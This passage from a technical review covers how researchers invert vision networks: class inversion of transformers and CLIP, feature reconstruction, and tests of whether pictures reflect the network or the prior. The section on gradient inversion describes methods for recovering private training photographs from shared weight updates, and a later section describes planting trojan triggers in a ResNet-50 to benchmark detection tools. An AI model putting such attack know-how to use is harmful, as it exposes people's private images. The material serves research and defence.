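The final layer may also contribute to scattered content. Ghiasi and colleagues applied ViT-B16's final classification step, which normally uses the class token, to each patch token instead. Average accuracy was 75.75%, compared with 84.20% for the intact network, so the last layer had evidently spread similar information to all the tokens. Before that layer, units were active mainly on the relevant parts of an image. If the class score depends on information pooled from the whole image, it may depend little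 on where the search places an object's parts.

### Sparse Model Inversion: dropping patches

Direct inversion of large transformers is slow. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured 10.21 inversion steps per second for a small ResNet and 1.79 for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, at the same image size. Like Yin and colleagues, they wanted images for making other networks without the original training data.

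The method saves time by processing fewer patches. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps, it drops the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest attention weights from the class token in the last layer. This leaves about 47 of the original 196 patches, and the search continues on these until step 4,000. The dropped patches appear as black squares in the finished image.

This made inversion 2.57 times faster for DeiT-Tiny and 3.79 times faster for DeiT-Base. Hu and colleagues then used the images for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. A quantized DeiT-Base with 4-bit weights reached 77.51% accuracy on ImageNet with sparse images and 75.99% with complete ones. The results for DeiT-Tiny were 64.04% with sparse images and 64.28% with complete ones.

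Hu and colleagues assume that low-attention patches are unimportant background. They leave out backgrounds because many are noise, and others contain objects or scenery that the network has learned to associate with the class, such as a lake and mountains behind a bird. They call the appearance of such scenery "hallucination" because the association is not causal, and they do not want to pass that association on to another network.

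For interpretation, however, this scenery may be the most valuable part of the picture. If the network associates birds with lakes, a picture that includes the lake is more faithful to what the network learned than one with a black square in its place. Removing patches makes the images better training data, but it may also remove evidence of how the network reaches its decisions. The method also finishes choosing the patches after 300 steps, when much of the image may still be noise.

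### Patch Rebirth: letting weak patches develop

In *Patch Rebirth*, Heo and Choi (2025) question whether the dropped patches were uninformative. They repeated sparse inversion while keeping the patches with the most attention, those with the least, a random selection, or the top of the image. A DeiT-Base student trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images reached between 92.52% and 92.75% accuracy in each case, and accuracy was lowest with the usual choice of high-attention patches.

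In one example, a search for a bee could use only the top part of the image. That part contained nothing recognizable after 2,000 steps but clearly showed a bee after 4,000. Heo and Choi call this the "Re-Birth" effect. The bee's position is therefore weak evidence about the network, because the search could have built one elsewhere.

Their method, Patch Rebirth Inversion, makes several sparse images from one search. With four images and 196 patches, it works as follows:

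1. Optimize all the patches for 1,000 steps.
2. Remove the 49 patches with the most attention and save them as the first image.
3. Optimize the other 147 patches for another 1,000 steps, then save the best 49 as the second image.
4. Repeat this for the third image, and save the last 49 patches after step 4,000.

Sparse Model Inversion discards weak patches, whereas Patch Rebirth saves the strong ones and optimizes the weak ones for longer. Heo and Choi compared both with dense inversion, which optimizes every patch throughout. The table below gives each method's speed in producing a batch of 128 images from DeiT-Base, followed by the ImageNet accuracy of a DeiT-Base quantized to 4-bit weights. The last two columns give the CIFAR-100 accuracy of students taught by a DeiT-Base.

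| Method | Steps per second | Quantized network | DeiT-Base student | DeiT-Tiny student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense inversion | 1.10 | 80.19% | 79.76% | 54.90% |
| Sparse Model Inversion, 76% of patches removed | 3.92 | 79.85% | 77.55% | 24.31% |
| Patch Rebirth, four images per search | 6.40 | 80.15% | 79.57% | 43.32% |

With seven images per search, Patch Rebirth ran at 11.81 steps per second, more than ten times as fast as dense inversion. But this speed reduced the small student's accuracy to only 21.27%. With two images per search, the student reached 54.57%, almost as high as with dense inversion.

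The two papers report opposite effects of dropping patches on a small student's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report 90.08% for a DeiT-Tiny student with sparse images and 69.51% with dense ones, while Heo and Choi report 55.22% with sparse images and 76.67% with dense ones. Hu and colleagues used a teacher of the same size as the student and trained only the student's final layer, whereas Heo and Choi used the larger DeiT-Base as the teacher. An inverted image's value as training data therefore depends on how it is used, so these accuracies are an uncertain guide to what the image contains.

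In another experiment, Heo and Choi trained a student only on Patch Rebirth images made for the class "airplane", and it classified all ten CIFAR-10 classes with 93.84% accuracy. The student learned from the teacher's full set of output probabilities, which can contain information about other classes even when the intended class is always the same. The images saved early in a search were among the more useful for training, even though they often had low class confidence and would make poor illustrations of an airplane.

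### Whose prior is in a borrowed statistic?

The pictures in "Patch Rebirth" come from a different procedure than the accuracy figures. For the accuracy experiments, Heo and Choi inverted DeiT networks with a classification loss and a total variation penalty. For the pictures, they inverted a CLIP-based ViT B-32 and added batch normalization borrowed from convolutional networks to make the images clearer. They took this idea from GradViT, a gradient inversion method.

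In outline, the search for a picture then minimizes

L(T(x), y) + λ TV(x) + γ R_C(x),

where L is the classification loss, T is the transformer, y is the chosen class, and TV is total variation. R_C is DeepInversion's penalty, but with the activations and stored statistics of a convolutional network C instead of those of the target network. The weights λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

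C has its own architecture and training photographs. If two pictures of a bee score equally well on the transformer, C's statistics can determine which one appears. The texture of the wings or the flower behind the bee may therefore reflect C's training data rather than the transformer.

The borrowed penalty is therefore similar to a pretrained generator, but weaker, because it does not limit the search to a fixed range of images. It is still a prior learned outside the target network, so direct inversion can also carry bias from another model's training photographs.

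The accuracy figures are stronger evidence for the Re-Birth effect than the pictures are. Random and low-attention patches trained students well without the borrowed penalty, but the clear outlines of the bee could depend heavily on C. One test would be to run the same search without R_C, and then with statistics from several networks trained on different photographs. Details that change with C are unlikely to come from the transformer.

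### What direct inversion of CLIP exposed

A direct search without borrowed statistics can still find specific and disturbing content. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) searched for images that match a text prompt, mostly using a CLIP model with a ViT-B16 image network. The objective was the same cosine similarity as in Direct Ascent Synthesis. The hand-written prior combined total variation, a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel values, and random changes such as rotation, scaling, colour jitter and noise. Each search took 3,400 steps and increased the resolution from 64 to 128 and then to 224 pixels.

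An image synthesized from CLIP for the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. This fits earlier evidence that CLIP often treats a sentence as a collection of words and fails to match adjectives to the right nouns.

Other harmless prompts produced sexual images. An automatic safety checker flagged images for "A beautiful landscape" in three searches from different random starts, as well as images for a map of Africa and a scientist doing research. Kazemi and colleagues checked whether the landscape prompt was close to sexual words in CLIP's embedding space, but its 20 nearest words were all innocuous. The words nearest to the finished image were mostly insults and obscenities. Many of these have no obvious connection with nudity, so the image may also have been out of distribution for CLIP.

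A comparison between models provides the clearest evidence that the content came from CLIP. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine celebrity names, using three CLIP models with the same type of image network but different training data. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of captioned images from the web. The table shows the average number of flagged images per name.

| Training data | Five women | Four men |
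|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |

The search's hand-written prior contains no pictures of people and cannot easily explain why the count for women falls from 66.2 to 17.2 when the model changes. But the counts include any mistakes by the safety checker and vary widely between individuals, from 9 to 94 among the women for OpenAI's model.

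Kazemi and colleagues looked for gender bias in a similar way. They made 100 images for each prompt and used a different CLIP model to label each image as showing a man or a woman. It labelled 98 of the images for "A successful student in university" as men. It labelled all 100 images of a nurse as women, but only 3 of a mechanic and 1 of a firefighter. When the prompt specified a gender, at least 98% of the labels matched it.

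The result for successful students may reflect a general tendency to show men rather than a link between men and success, since only 3 images of "a person with a low-paying job" and 4 of a thief received the label "woman". The second CLIP model could also share the first one's stereotypes and label an ambiguous image of a mechanic as a man.

The percentages do not measure the strength of the association either. The search repeatedly adjusts the image to improve the match, so a small but consistent advantage for pictures of men could produce men nearly every time. Kazemi and colleagues also caution that behaviour found by using CLIP to generate images may not appear in its normal uses, such as matching existing photographs with captions.

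### Could a filtered generator have shown the same thing?

Kazemi and colleagues did not test a generator, so its effect can only be inferred from how GAN-based inversion works. Suppose someone trained a generator only on images that had passed a strict nudity filter, then used it to invert CLIP with the prompt "A beautiful landscape". The generator would probably be unable to produce a clearly sexual image (a range error), or would do so only from very unusual codes (a weighting error). The search would return a landscape, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that CLIP did not associate the prompt with sexual images.

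A face generator such as StyleGAN2 is an extreme case. Searching its outputs for a match to a celebrity's name would probably produce a convincing portrait whether or not CLIP associates that name with nude bodies.

Filtering would not guarantee this outcome, because a generator can sometimes combine familiar shapes and skin colours into something that was not in its training images, and a strong enough gradient might push it to do so. By contrast, an unfiltered generator trained on many sexual images of women could add such content itself, and a flagged picture would then no longer be good evidence about CLIP.

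A direct test would invert the same three CLIP models with two generators that differ only in whether their training images were filtered. If the generator trained on filtered images produced harmless pictures for all three models, while direct inversion still showed large differences between the models, the filtering would have hidden those differences.

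## Reconstructing a given image from inside a transformer

Feature inversion starts from a photograph, so researchers can measure how far the reconstruction is from the original, which they cannot do with class inversion. However, a close match does not prove that the transformer kept the information, because the reconstruction method may have filled it in.

There are four main routes from a transformer's internal numbers back to an image:

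| Route | What goes in | What training or search adjusts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | Activations | The decoder's weights, using many photographs | Blur, or details typical of those photographs |
| Untrained network (deep image prior) | Activations | The weights of a new network, for one image | Missing fine detail, or a blank picture |
| Calibrated backward pass | Activations, and gradients computed at the original photograph | A scale and an offset for each channel | Faint pictures that match the original weakly |
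| Weight gradients | The update that the photograph caused in training | The image | Patches in the wrong places |

### Why squared error produces blur and bias

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained each of their 2015 decoders, f, to minimize the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖² over ImageNet photographs, where φ stands for the activations that photograph x caused. For any given φ, setting the derivative with respect to f(φ) to zero gives

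f(φ) = E[x | φ].

This is the average of all natural images that could have caused those activations, weighted by how common they are.

If a stripe is equally likely to be in either of two pixels, the correct values are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Guessing one of these gives an average squared error of 1, while grey, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5, so a decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs a grey blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation a layer ignores.

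When the possibilities are not equally common, the same formula produces bias. Suppose the two numbers are now the redness and greenness of a stop sign, and the activations identify the sign but not its colour. If 95% of the signs in the training photographs are red, the decoder outputs (0.95, 0.05), even for a green sign. This filling-in error comes from the decoder's own training images and occurs without any GAN.

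Dosovitskiy and Brox observed this effect when they inverted older, hand-designed image descriptors, which record properties such as edge direction. They computed the descriptors from greyscale photographs but trained the decoders to output colour. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour information. They left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. Correctly green grass in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the inverted network preserved the grass's colour.

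Changing the colour of the original is a better test of whether a reconstruction reflects the activations or the decoder's training data. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green and blue, a decoder could recover the colour from the last layer of CaffeNet. The activations must have contained the colour, because a decoder that relied on typical apples would have ignored the change. Most of the information was in the low scores of unlikely classes, and the five highest scores mattered little.

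### Modular inversion of DETR, ViT, Swin and DeiT III

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, applied trained decoders to four transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DeiT III has the same architecture but a different training procedure. Swin merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. DETR, the Detection Transformer, outputs a box and a class for each object it finds. It processes an image with a convolutional network, a transformer encoder, an object decoder and a prediction head. (The object decoder is part of DETR and does not produce images.)

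An ordinary inverse decoder learns to go from one stage straight back to the pixels. Rathjens and colleagues instead trained a small inverse module for each stage, which learns to recover the output of the stage before it. To reconstruct an image from DETR's object decoder, they run three modules in sequence:

1. The first estimates the encoder's output from the object decoder's output.
2. The second estimates the convolutional network's output from that estimate.
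3. The third turns the result into an image.

Each module minimizes squared error, but only the last one works with pixels. Modules also need fewer weights and less training time, since every deeper stage can reuse the modules of the earlier stages. For DETR, they had 96 million weights in total, compared with 358 million for a set of ordinary decoders, and one pass through the training data took 51 minutes instead of 114.

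Rathjens and colleagues then built ordinary decoders from the same parts and trained them end to end. Each cell in the table below gives the modular result first and the end-to-end result second. The task score is the target network's performance on the reconstructed images, measured by classification accuracy or, for DETR, by average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1.

| Stage inverted | Pixel error × 100 | FID | Task score |
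|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, object decoder | 9.37 / 6.41 | 156.1 / 309.5 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Swin, last stage | 2.91 / 1.78 | 85.5 / 106.5 | 0.46 / 0.17 |
| ViT, encoder output | 0.94 / 0.75 | 43.6 / 34.8 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| DeiT III, encoder output | 1.12 / 0.48 | 41.9 / 21.8 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

The end-to-end decoders, which were trained to minimise pixel error, had lower pixel error in all four cases. Where DETR had discarded information, their averaging produced grey areas without structure. The modules also average, but over intermediate activations, and later modules turn the result into more definite shapes and stronger colours.

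These definite shapes can be less accurate than a plain grey image. From DETR's object decoder onward, the modular reconstructions had a higher pixel error than the average image of the dataset. They contain recognizable objects, so pixel error alone understates how much information the activations hold, but DETR detected almost nothing in the reconstructions.

Much of the blur seems to come from information that an ordinary network discards, rather than from a weak decoder. Rathjens and colleagues retrained DETR and ViT to support reconstruction as well as their original tasks. Giving reconstruction more weight made the images sharper but made the networks worse at detection and classification. Dosovitskiy and Brox had found a similar improvement in the images when they trained CaffeNet's weights along with the decoder's. However, retraining may also have put the information into a form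 that is easier to decode.

ViT kept far more detail than DETR. It correctly classified 60% of the images reconstructed from its encoder output, compared with 84% of the nearly perfect reconstructions from its patch embedding, the first linear step. Ghiasi and colleagues had concluded that patch tokens preserve spatial information in every layer except the last attention block. Since the encoder output comes after that block, the reconstructions suggest that much local detail remains after it, even if every token also carries similar evidence about the class.

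### Red stop signs and an invented suit

Rathjens and colleagues repeated the apple test on a larger scale. They recoloured objects in six ways, such as making them blue or grey, and reconstructed the altered images. The new colours remained visible at every stage of ViT. In DETR, they faded in the encoder and had almost disappeared by the object decoder, where a green stop sign was reconstructed as red and a grey giraffe as yellow.

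Shapes and context changed as well. In the reconstructions, a horse faced the other way, some bollards were missing, and a man wearing a tie now also wore a suit. When the inverse modules received only the most likely class and the box for each object, a dark shape resembling another person appeared beside the horse.

Rathjens and colleagues conclude that DETR represents objects as prototypes and has learned which things occur together. But the typical colours and the suit may have come from the inverse modules, which learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which stop signs are normally red and ties often go with suits. If DETR's activations are the same for a red sign and a green one, a decoder trained to minimise squared error can only output the average colour of such signs in its training set. If the modules had learned from photographs of blue stop signs, the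 reconstructed signs would probably have been blue.

In a separate test, recolouring whole images lowered ViT's classification accuracy but did not affect DETR's detection performance. DETR therefore depends little on colour, which fits the finding that colour fades inside it but does not show that it represents stop signs as red. Rathjens and colleagues also compared several trained versions of each module to rule out random variation, but versions trained on the same photographs can share the same bias.

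### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2

Reconstruction can also show how training affects what information a network keeps. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) studied vision encoders, which turn images into features that other systems use. A typical encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels outputs as many numbers as the image contains, so any loss of information comes from what the encoder has learned and not from the size of its output.

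Their decoder consists of four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result. They trained it to minimize squared error on 115,000 COCO photographs while keeping the encoder's weights fixed. Before decoding, they divide each token by its length, because a few unusually long tokens can otherwise cause trouble. This also removes any information stored in the lengths.

Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared two encoders with the same architecture, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, whereas SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. They measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP or SigLIP2 embeddings of each reconstruction and its original. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, from 224 to 512 pixels (p < 0.01 for each).

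Both decoders learned from the same photographs, so guesses about the usual colour of grass would help both. The difference more likely comes from the encoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute it to the additional training tasks, but SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual captions, while SigLIP had only English ones. Similar embeddings also do not guarantee similar pixels, especially in fine detail.

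Allakhverdov and colleagues also tried altering the features instead of the photograph. They collected pairs of images that differed only in having red and blue swapped, and fitted a matrix Q that turns the features of one into those of the other. They required Q to preserve the length of every token and to undo itself when applied twice, just as a second swap restores the original colours. Applying such a matrix to an image's features changed the colours of the reconstruction in a predictable way. The colours would have stayed the same if the decoder had chosen them only from the kinds of objects present.

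### Optimization through an untrained network

*Deep image prior* uses no training photographs. It starts with a convolutional network that has random weights and a fixed random input, then adjusts the weights until the network's output image produces the recorded activations in the target network. These weights are the adjustable numbers u in the general loop for direct inversion.

Because this network learns from a single set of activations, it cannot add a lawn learned from other photographs. It still has a prior, since its architecture produces smooth areas and repeated patterns more readily than noise. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) chose it over GANs and diffusion models to avoid bias from training data.

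One experiment tested how far activations could move from their original values before the photograph became unrecoverable. It added random noise to the activations of 64 ImageNet photographs and ran 10,000 search steps for each reconstruction. The distance between the original and noisy activations was defined as 1 minus their correlation. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations. Even then, reconstructions from the early layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, were within 0.1 of the original images by the same kind of measure.

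DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, also gave accurate reconstructions from its early and middle layers despite heavy noise. For CLIP, Onoo and colleagues report good recovery from early layers but describe the reconstructions as unstable. With the larger CLIP model, the search often produced an image of a single colour, whichever layer it started from.

This combination of prior and search is a more likely cause of the blank picture than CLIP having discarded the image, because other direct searches have found detailed content in CLIP. The failure is at least obvious, which it might not have been with a pretrained generator.

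Onoo and colleagues ran two controls to see how much the prior contributed. In one, they optimized pixels directly, without the untrained network, and report that their findings for VGG19 held. In the other, they removed the target network and used the prior alone to restore noisy images. The table gives the largest distance, averaged over images, at which each version still recovered the original.

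| Where the noise was added | Largest recoverable distance |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with the prior alone | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first block | 0.81 |
| VGG19, third block | 0.73 |
| VGG19, fourth block | 0.40 |
| VGG19, fifth block | 0.11 |

The prior can remove a lot of noise by itself, but not enough to explain the results for the early blocks. In the fourth block, the result is not clearly better than the prior's, because the standard deviation across images is 0.30. Onoo and colleagues report the pixel control only for VGG19, so how much the prior contributes to the transformer reconstructions is unknown.

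Onoo and colleagues also found that when the original image was random static, the search could not recover it from noisy activations at any VGG19 layer. They take this as a sign that the network represents natural images more robustly than static. But the prior suppresses static, so it may have caused some of these failures.

The method is also slow. Running it on one photograph, with one VGG19 layer and ten noise levels, took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder needed about 5 milliseconds per image once trained.

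### A calibrated backward pass

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) runs the target network backwards instead of training a decoder. The method passes one channel's activations back to the pixels by ordinary backpropagation, which gives the gradient of half the sum of the squared activations.

Such a gradient does not necessarily resemble the image. In the earlier network, with the score s = 2a − b, the image (1, 1) has a score of 1, and the gradient of ½s² is s × (2, −1) = (2, −1). This gradient is positive for a and negative for b, although the two pixels are equally bright.

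Shu therefore corrects the backward signal between the network's blocks and again near the pixels. For each channel, the correction subtracts the mean over all positions, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, to minimize the absolute pixel difference between a weighted sum of the channel pictures and the original photograph.

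Each scale and offset applies to a whole channel, so the correction cannot add a new shape in a particular place. The spatial patterns come from the target network's gradients. Training photographs can influence the balance of colours and channels, but they are much less able to add an object than they are with a trained decoder.

Most of the paper concerns convolutional networks. Shu also tested ViT-B/16 on 185 photographs of pets, using the 128 feature dimensions with the strongest activations:

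| Backward pass | Correlation with the photograph | Contrast relative to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Trained corrections | 0.217 | 0.081 |
| Untrained corrections | 0.009 | 0.069 |
| Raw gradient | −0.038 | 0.003 |

Untrained corrections raised the contrast nearly as much as trained ones but produced almost no resemblance to the photograph. The improvement in correlation therefore comes from the learned values. The match is still weak, since a correlation of 0.217 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in pixel values. The pictures are also so faint that Shu raised their contrast for display.

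The backward pass uses more than the chosen layer's activations, because its gradients also depend on how every earlier layer processed the original photograph, including which tokens attended to which. A contour in the picture may therefore come from information that the chosen layer no longer contains. Dosovitskiy and Brox noted a similar feature of DeconvNet, an older method that records which positions had the largest values in intermediate layers. The calibrated pass can show how a layer's response depends on the pixels of one photograph, but it is a poor measure of what someone could recover from that layer alone.

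This also makes comparisons with other methods uneven. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Shu measured structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical. The calibrated pass scored 0.417, a decoder like Dosovitskiy and Brox's scored 0.159, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.075. The decoder and the search received only the deepest activations.

The ranking can depend on the size at which researchers compare images. On CIFAR-100 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the decoder scored 0.603 and the calibrated pass 0.329. When Shu evaluated the same outputs at the photographs' original size of 32 by 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.275 and the calibrated pass 0.444.

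### Reconstruction from weight gradients

Gradient inversion reconstructs a private photograph from a weight update. When all of a network's weights are trained, this update usually contains far more numbers than the photograph, so it can reveal details that a single layer's activations would not.

*APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identified a weakness specific to transformers. A vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch's token, so a small change in either has the same effect on the training loss. If the network learns its position embeddings, the shared update includes their gradients, which reveal how the loss depends on each token. The paper proves that, for a simplified transformer and under certain conditions, this is enough to determine the tokens exactly. As a defence, it recommends using fixed position embeddings or not sharing the gradients of learned ones.

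Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *GradViT*, recovered images from the gradients of standard vision transformers. Their objective has three terms:

- **Gradient matching** measures how far the candidate image's weight gradients are from the shared ones.
- **An image prior** measures how far the image's statistics are from those stored in the batch normalization layers of a pretrained convolutional network.
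- **Patch total variation** penalizes abrupt differences between patches.

A reconstruction from a transformer is likely to have some of the right patches in the wrong places. A misplaced patch usually creates a jump at its borders, so the patch term favours arrangements in which neighbouring patches fit together.

The image prior is the penalty that Heo and Choi later used for their pictures of bees. It can bias details that the gradients don't determine. But an update from the full network constrains the image much more tightly than a class label does, so fewer details depend on the prior.

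In *GradViT*, Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered images including faces at 112 by 112 pixels and ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224. They found that some layers reveal more about the original than others. They also report that vision transformers leak more than convolutional networks, despite having no batch normalization, and attribute this to the attention mechanism.

Later work examined training methods that share fewer gradients, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most of a pretrained network unchanged and trains only small added matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found that with LoRA, very different images can match the same update almost equally well. Searches from different starting points ended in different images, often with jumbled patches. A pretrained generator made the search easier but did not guarantee the right image,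 and some of its reconstructions were also jumbled.

However, LoRA does not make private photographs safe. When models also trained position embeddings in every layer, reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images improved by 10.14 decibels, reducing the squared error to about a tenth. This supports Lu and colleagues' warning about sharing position gradients.

Another possible defence is to make a network depend less on the order of its patches. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) tested training that shuffles patches and hides some of their positions. This training gave some protection against searches that match gradients, but the baseline attack did not perform at its best, so the protection against a stronger attack may be smaller.

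## Tests of whether the picture shows the network or the prior

Researchers can test an inversion method on a network whose preferred inputs they already know and check whether the pictures show those inputs. Nguyen and colleagues did this for DGN-AM in 2016 by training networks on altered photographs. Later studies planted hidden triggers in networks or measured how well the pictures helped people predict a network's behaviour.

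### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class, 2,000 in all. For one network, they cut the copied photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green. For the third, they blurred the copied photographs.

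They then ran DGN-AM on all three networks with the same generator, trained only on unaltered photographs. Neurons for the ordinary classes often produced coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Neurons for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. If the generator alone had determined layout, colour and sharpness, the two kinds of neuron would have produced similar pictures.

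This is good evidence that the generator can produce some images unlike its training photographs when the target network gives them higher scores. For these three properties, range and weighting errors were not large enough to hide the alteration. The experiment does not test filling-in errors, because each network had to distinguish an ordinary goose from a scrambled one, so the alteration strongly affected the score. The image of a scrambled lawn mower could still have included grass that had no effect on the neuron. A test would be to train a network on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, so that grass does not help it recognize them, and check whether the generator still adds grass.

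These tests have other limits. Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. The altered photographs still contained ImageNet objects, whose parts and textures the generator had learned. All three networks had the architecture that suits this generator best.

In a related experiment, Nguyen and colleagues examined why some pictures show a whole object in a typical pose and others do not. Pictures for dog classes, for example, often showed patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs. They split each of five classes that lacked typical views (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) in two, moving every photograph with a typical view into a new class, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The neurons for the new classes gave typical views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows, while the neurons for the remaining photographs gave pictures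 much like the earlier ones.

Typical views had been rare in the five original classes, ranging from 2% of the school bus photographs to 18% of the cup photographs. In five other classes, whose DGN-AM pictures often did show typical views, the views made up between 19% (joysticks) and 49% (bramblings, a kind of finch) of the photographs. The pose in a DGN-AM picture therefore seems to depend on what the target network learned as well as on the generator's prior.

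Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generator was copying its training photographs. For each picture, they looked for the closest training photograph of the same class, comparing both pixels and the activations of CaffeNet's layers, and found no sign of copying. A picture can still contain generator bias without being a copy, because the generator can arrange grass typical of its training photographs in new ways.

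The results were more mixed for networks trained on other data. The generator had worked well for the network that classified places, which was trained on MIT Places. For a network trained on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos of human actions, the pictures were recognizable but less clear. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because the network was a heavily modified version of CaffeNet, or because ImageNet mostly shows objects rather than people doing things. The poorer pictures from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 fit the first explanation. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so different training images cannot explain those results, although the networks' greater depth might.

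DGN-AM's poor results on faces suggest that its pictures can leave out what a neuron detects. Nguyen and colleagues compared its pictures of hidden neurons in CaffeNet with those from an earlier method that used hand-written priors. Both sets often showed the same feature, and DGN-AM's pictures usually had more realistic colours and textures, but not for the faces of people and animals. Someone who saw only the DGN-AM pictures could have failed to recognize a face detector.

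### Planted triggers

Judging pictures by eye is less of a problem if there is a correct answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created one by planting **trojans**, faults that make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled, so that it learned 12 trojans of three types:

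- **Patch triggers** are small pictures inserted into a photograph: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. The emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Style triggers** change the texture of the whole photograph, for example to look like jaguar fur or wood grain.
- **Object triggers** are real things already in the photograph: a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

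The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the object triggers worked on 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to make pictures of what leads the network to each wrong answer. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

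Four of the methods used activation maximization on a whole image. Two visualized the output neuron for the wrong class, and two visualized ten neurons in the previous layer that contribute strongly to that class. Each pair included one method that adjusted Fourier coefficients and one that used a CPPN, a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. The search fits the CPPN's weights from scratch, so it uses no training photographs.

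The other five methods look for a trigger that can change the network's answer:

- **TABOR** reconstructs a trigger with penalties on its size.
- **Adversarial patch** optimizes the pixels of a small patch, which the program inserts into many photographs.
- **RFLA-Perturb** also optimizes a patch, but does so by changing the internal activations of BigGAN, a pretrained generator.
- **RFLA-Gen** retrains BigGAN so that it produces many such patches.
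- **SNAFUE** uses BigGAN patches to find real photographs that have a similar effect on the network.

The table groups the results that Casper and colleagues report for individual trojans by type of trigger.

| Method | Patch | Style | Object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, earlier neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
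| CPPN, earlier neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The adversarial patch and RFLA-Perturb give the closest comparison of direct and GAN-based search, because both optimize a patch to cause the same wrong answer. The generator made little difference for patch triggers (48% against 51%) but a large one for object triggers (25% against 80%), probably because a generator trained on photographs makes a fork or a sandwich much easier to recognize. The best method for patch triggers, the CPPN applied to the output neuron, was direct. With only four triggers of each type, though, one unusual trigger can change an average considerably.

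Only 1 of the 100 people who saw RFLA-Gen's pictures for the fork trojan chose the fork, although 12 or 13 would have done so by guessing. The pictures must have led them towards another option. By contrast, 98 of 100 people chose the fork from the pictures made by RFLA-Perturb, which uses the same pretrained generator. Pictures from direct methods could mislead people too, as only 1 person in 100 identified the strawberry from the CPPN pictures of the output neuron.

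No method was generally successful with style triggers. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, but the difference from RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues still recommend using several methods, because each has a different prior and it is hard to predict which will fail on a given trojan.

The benchmark is better at detecting missing content than invented content. If the generator added a tablecloth under a fork, people would still choose the fork and the method would get full marks. Choosing from eight options is also easier than naming an unknown trigger. Casper and colleagues add that finding a trojan may be much easier than finding a natural fault, since networks tend to learn trojans as strong associations.

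A public competition used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of RFLA-Gen, which retrained BigGAN while penalizing patches that resembled the target class. MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*, lists a direct method, Prototype Generation, last of the four entries.

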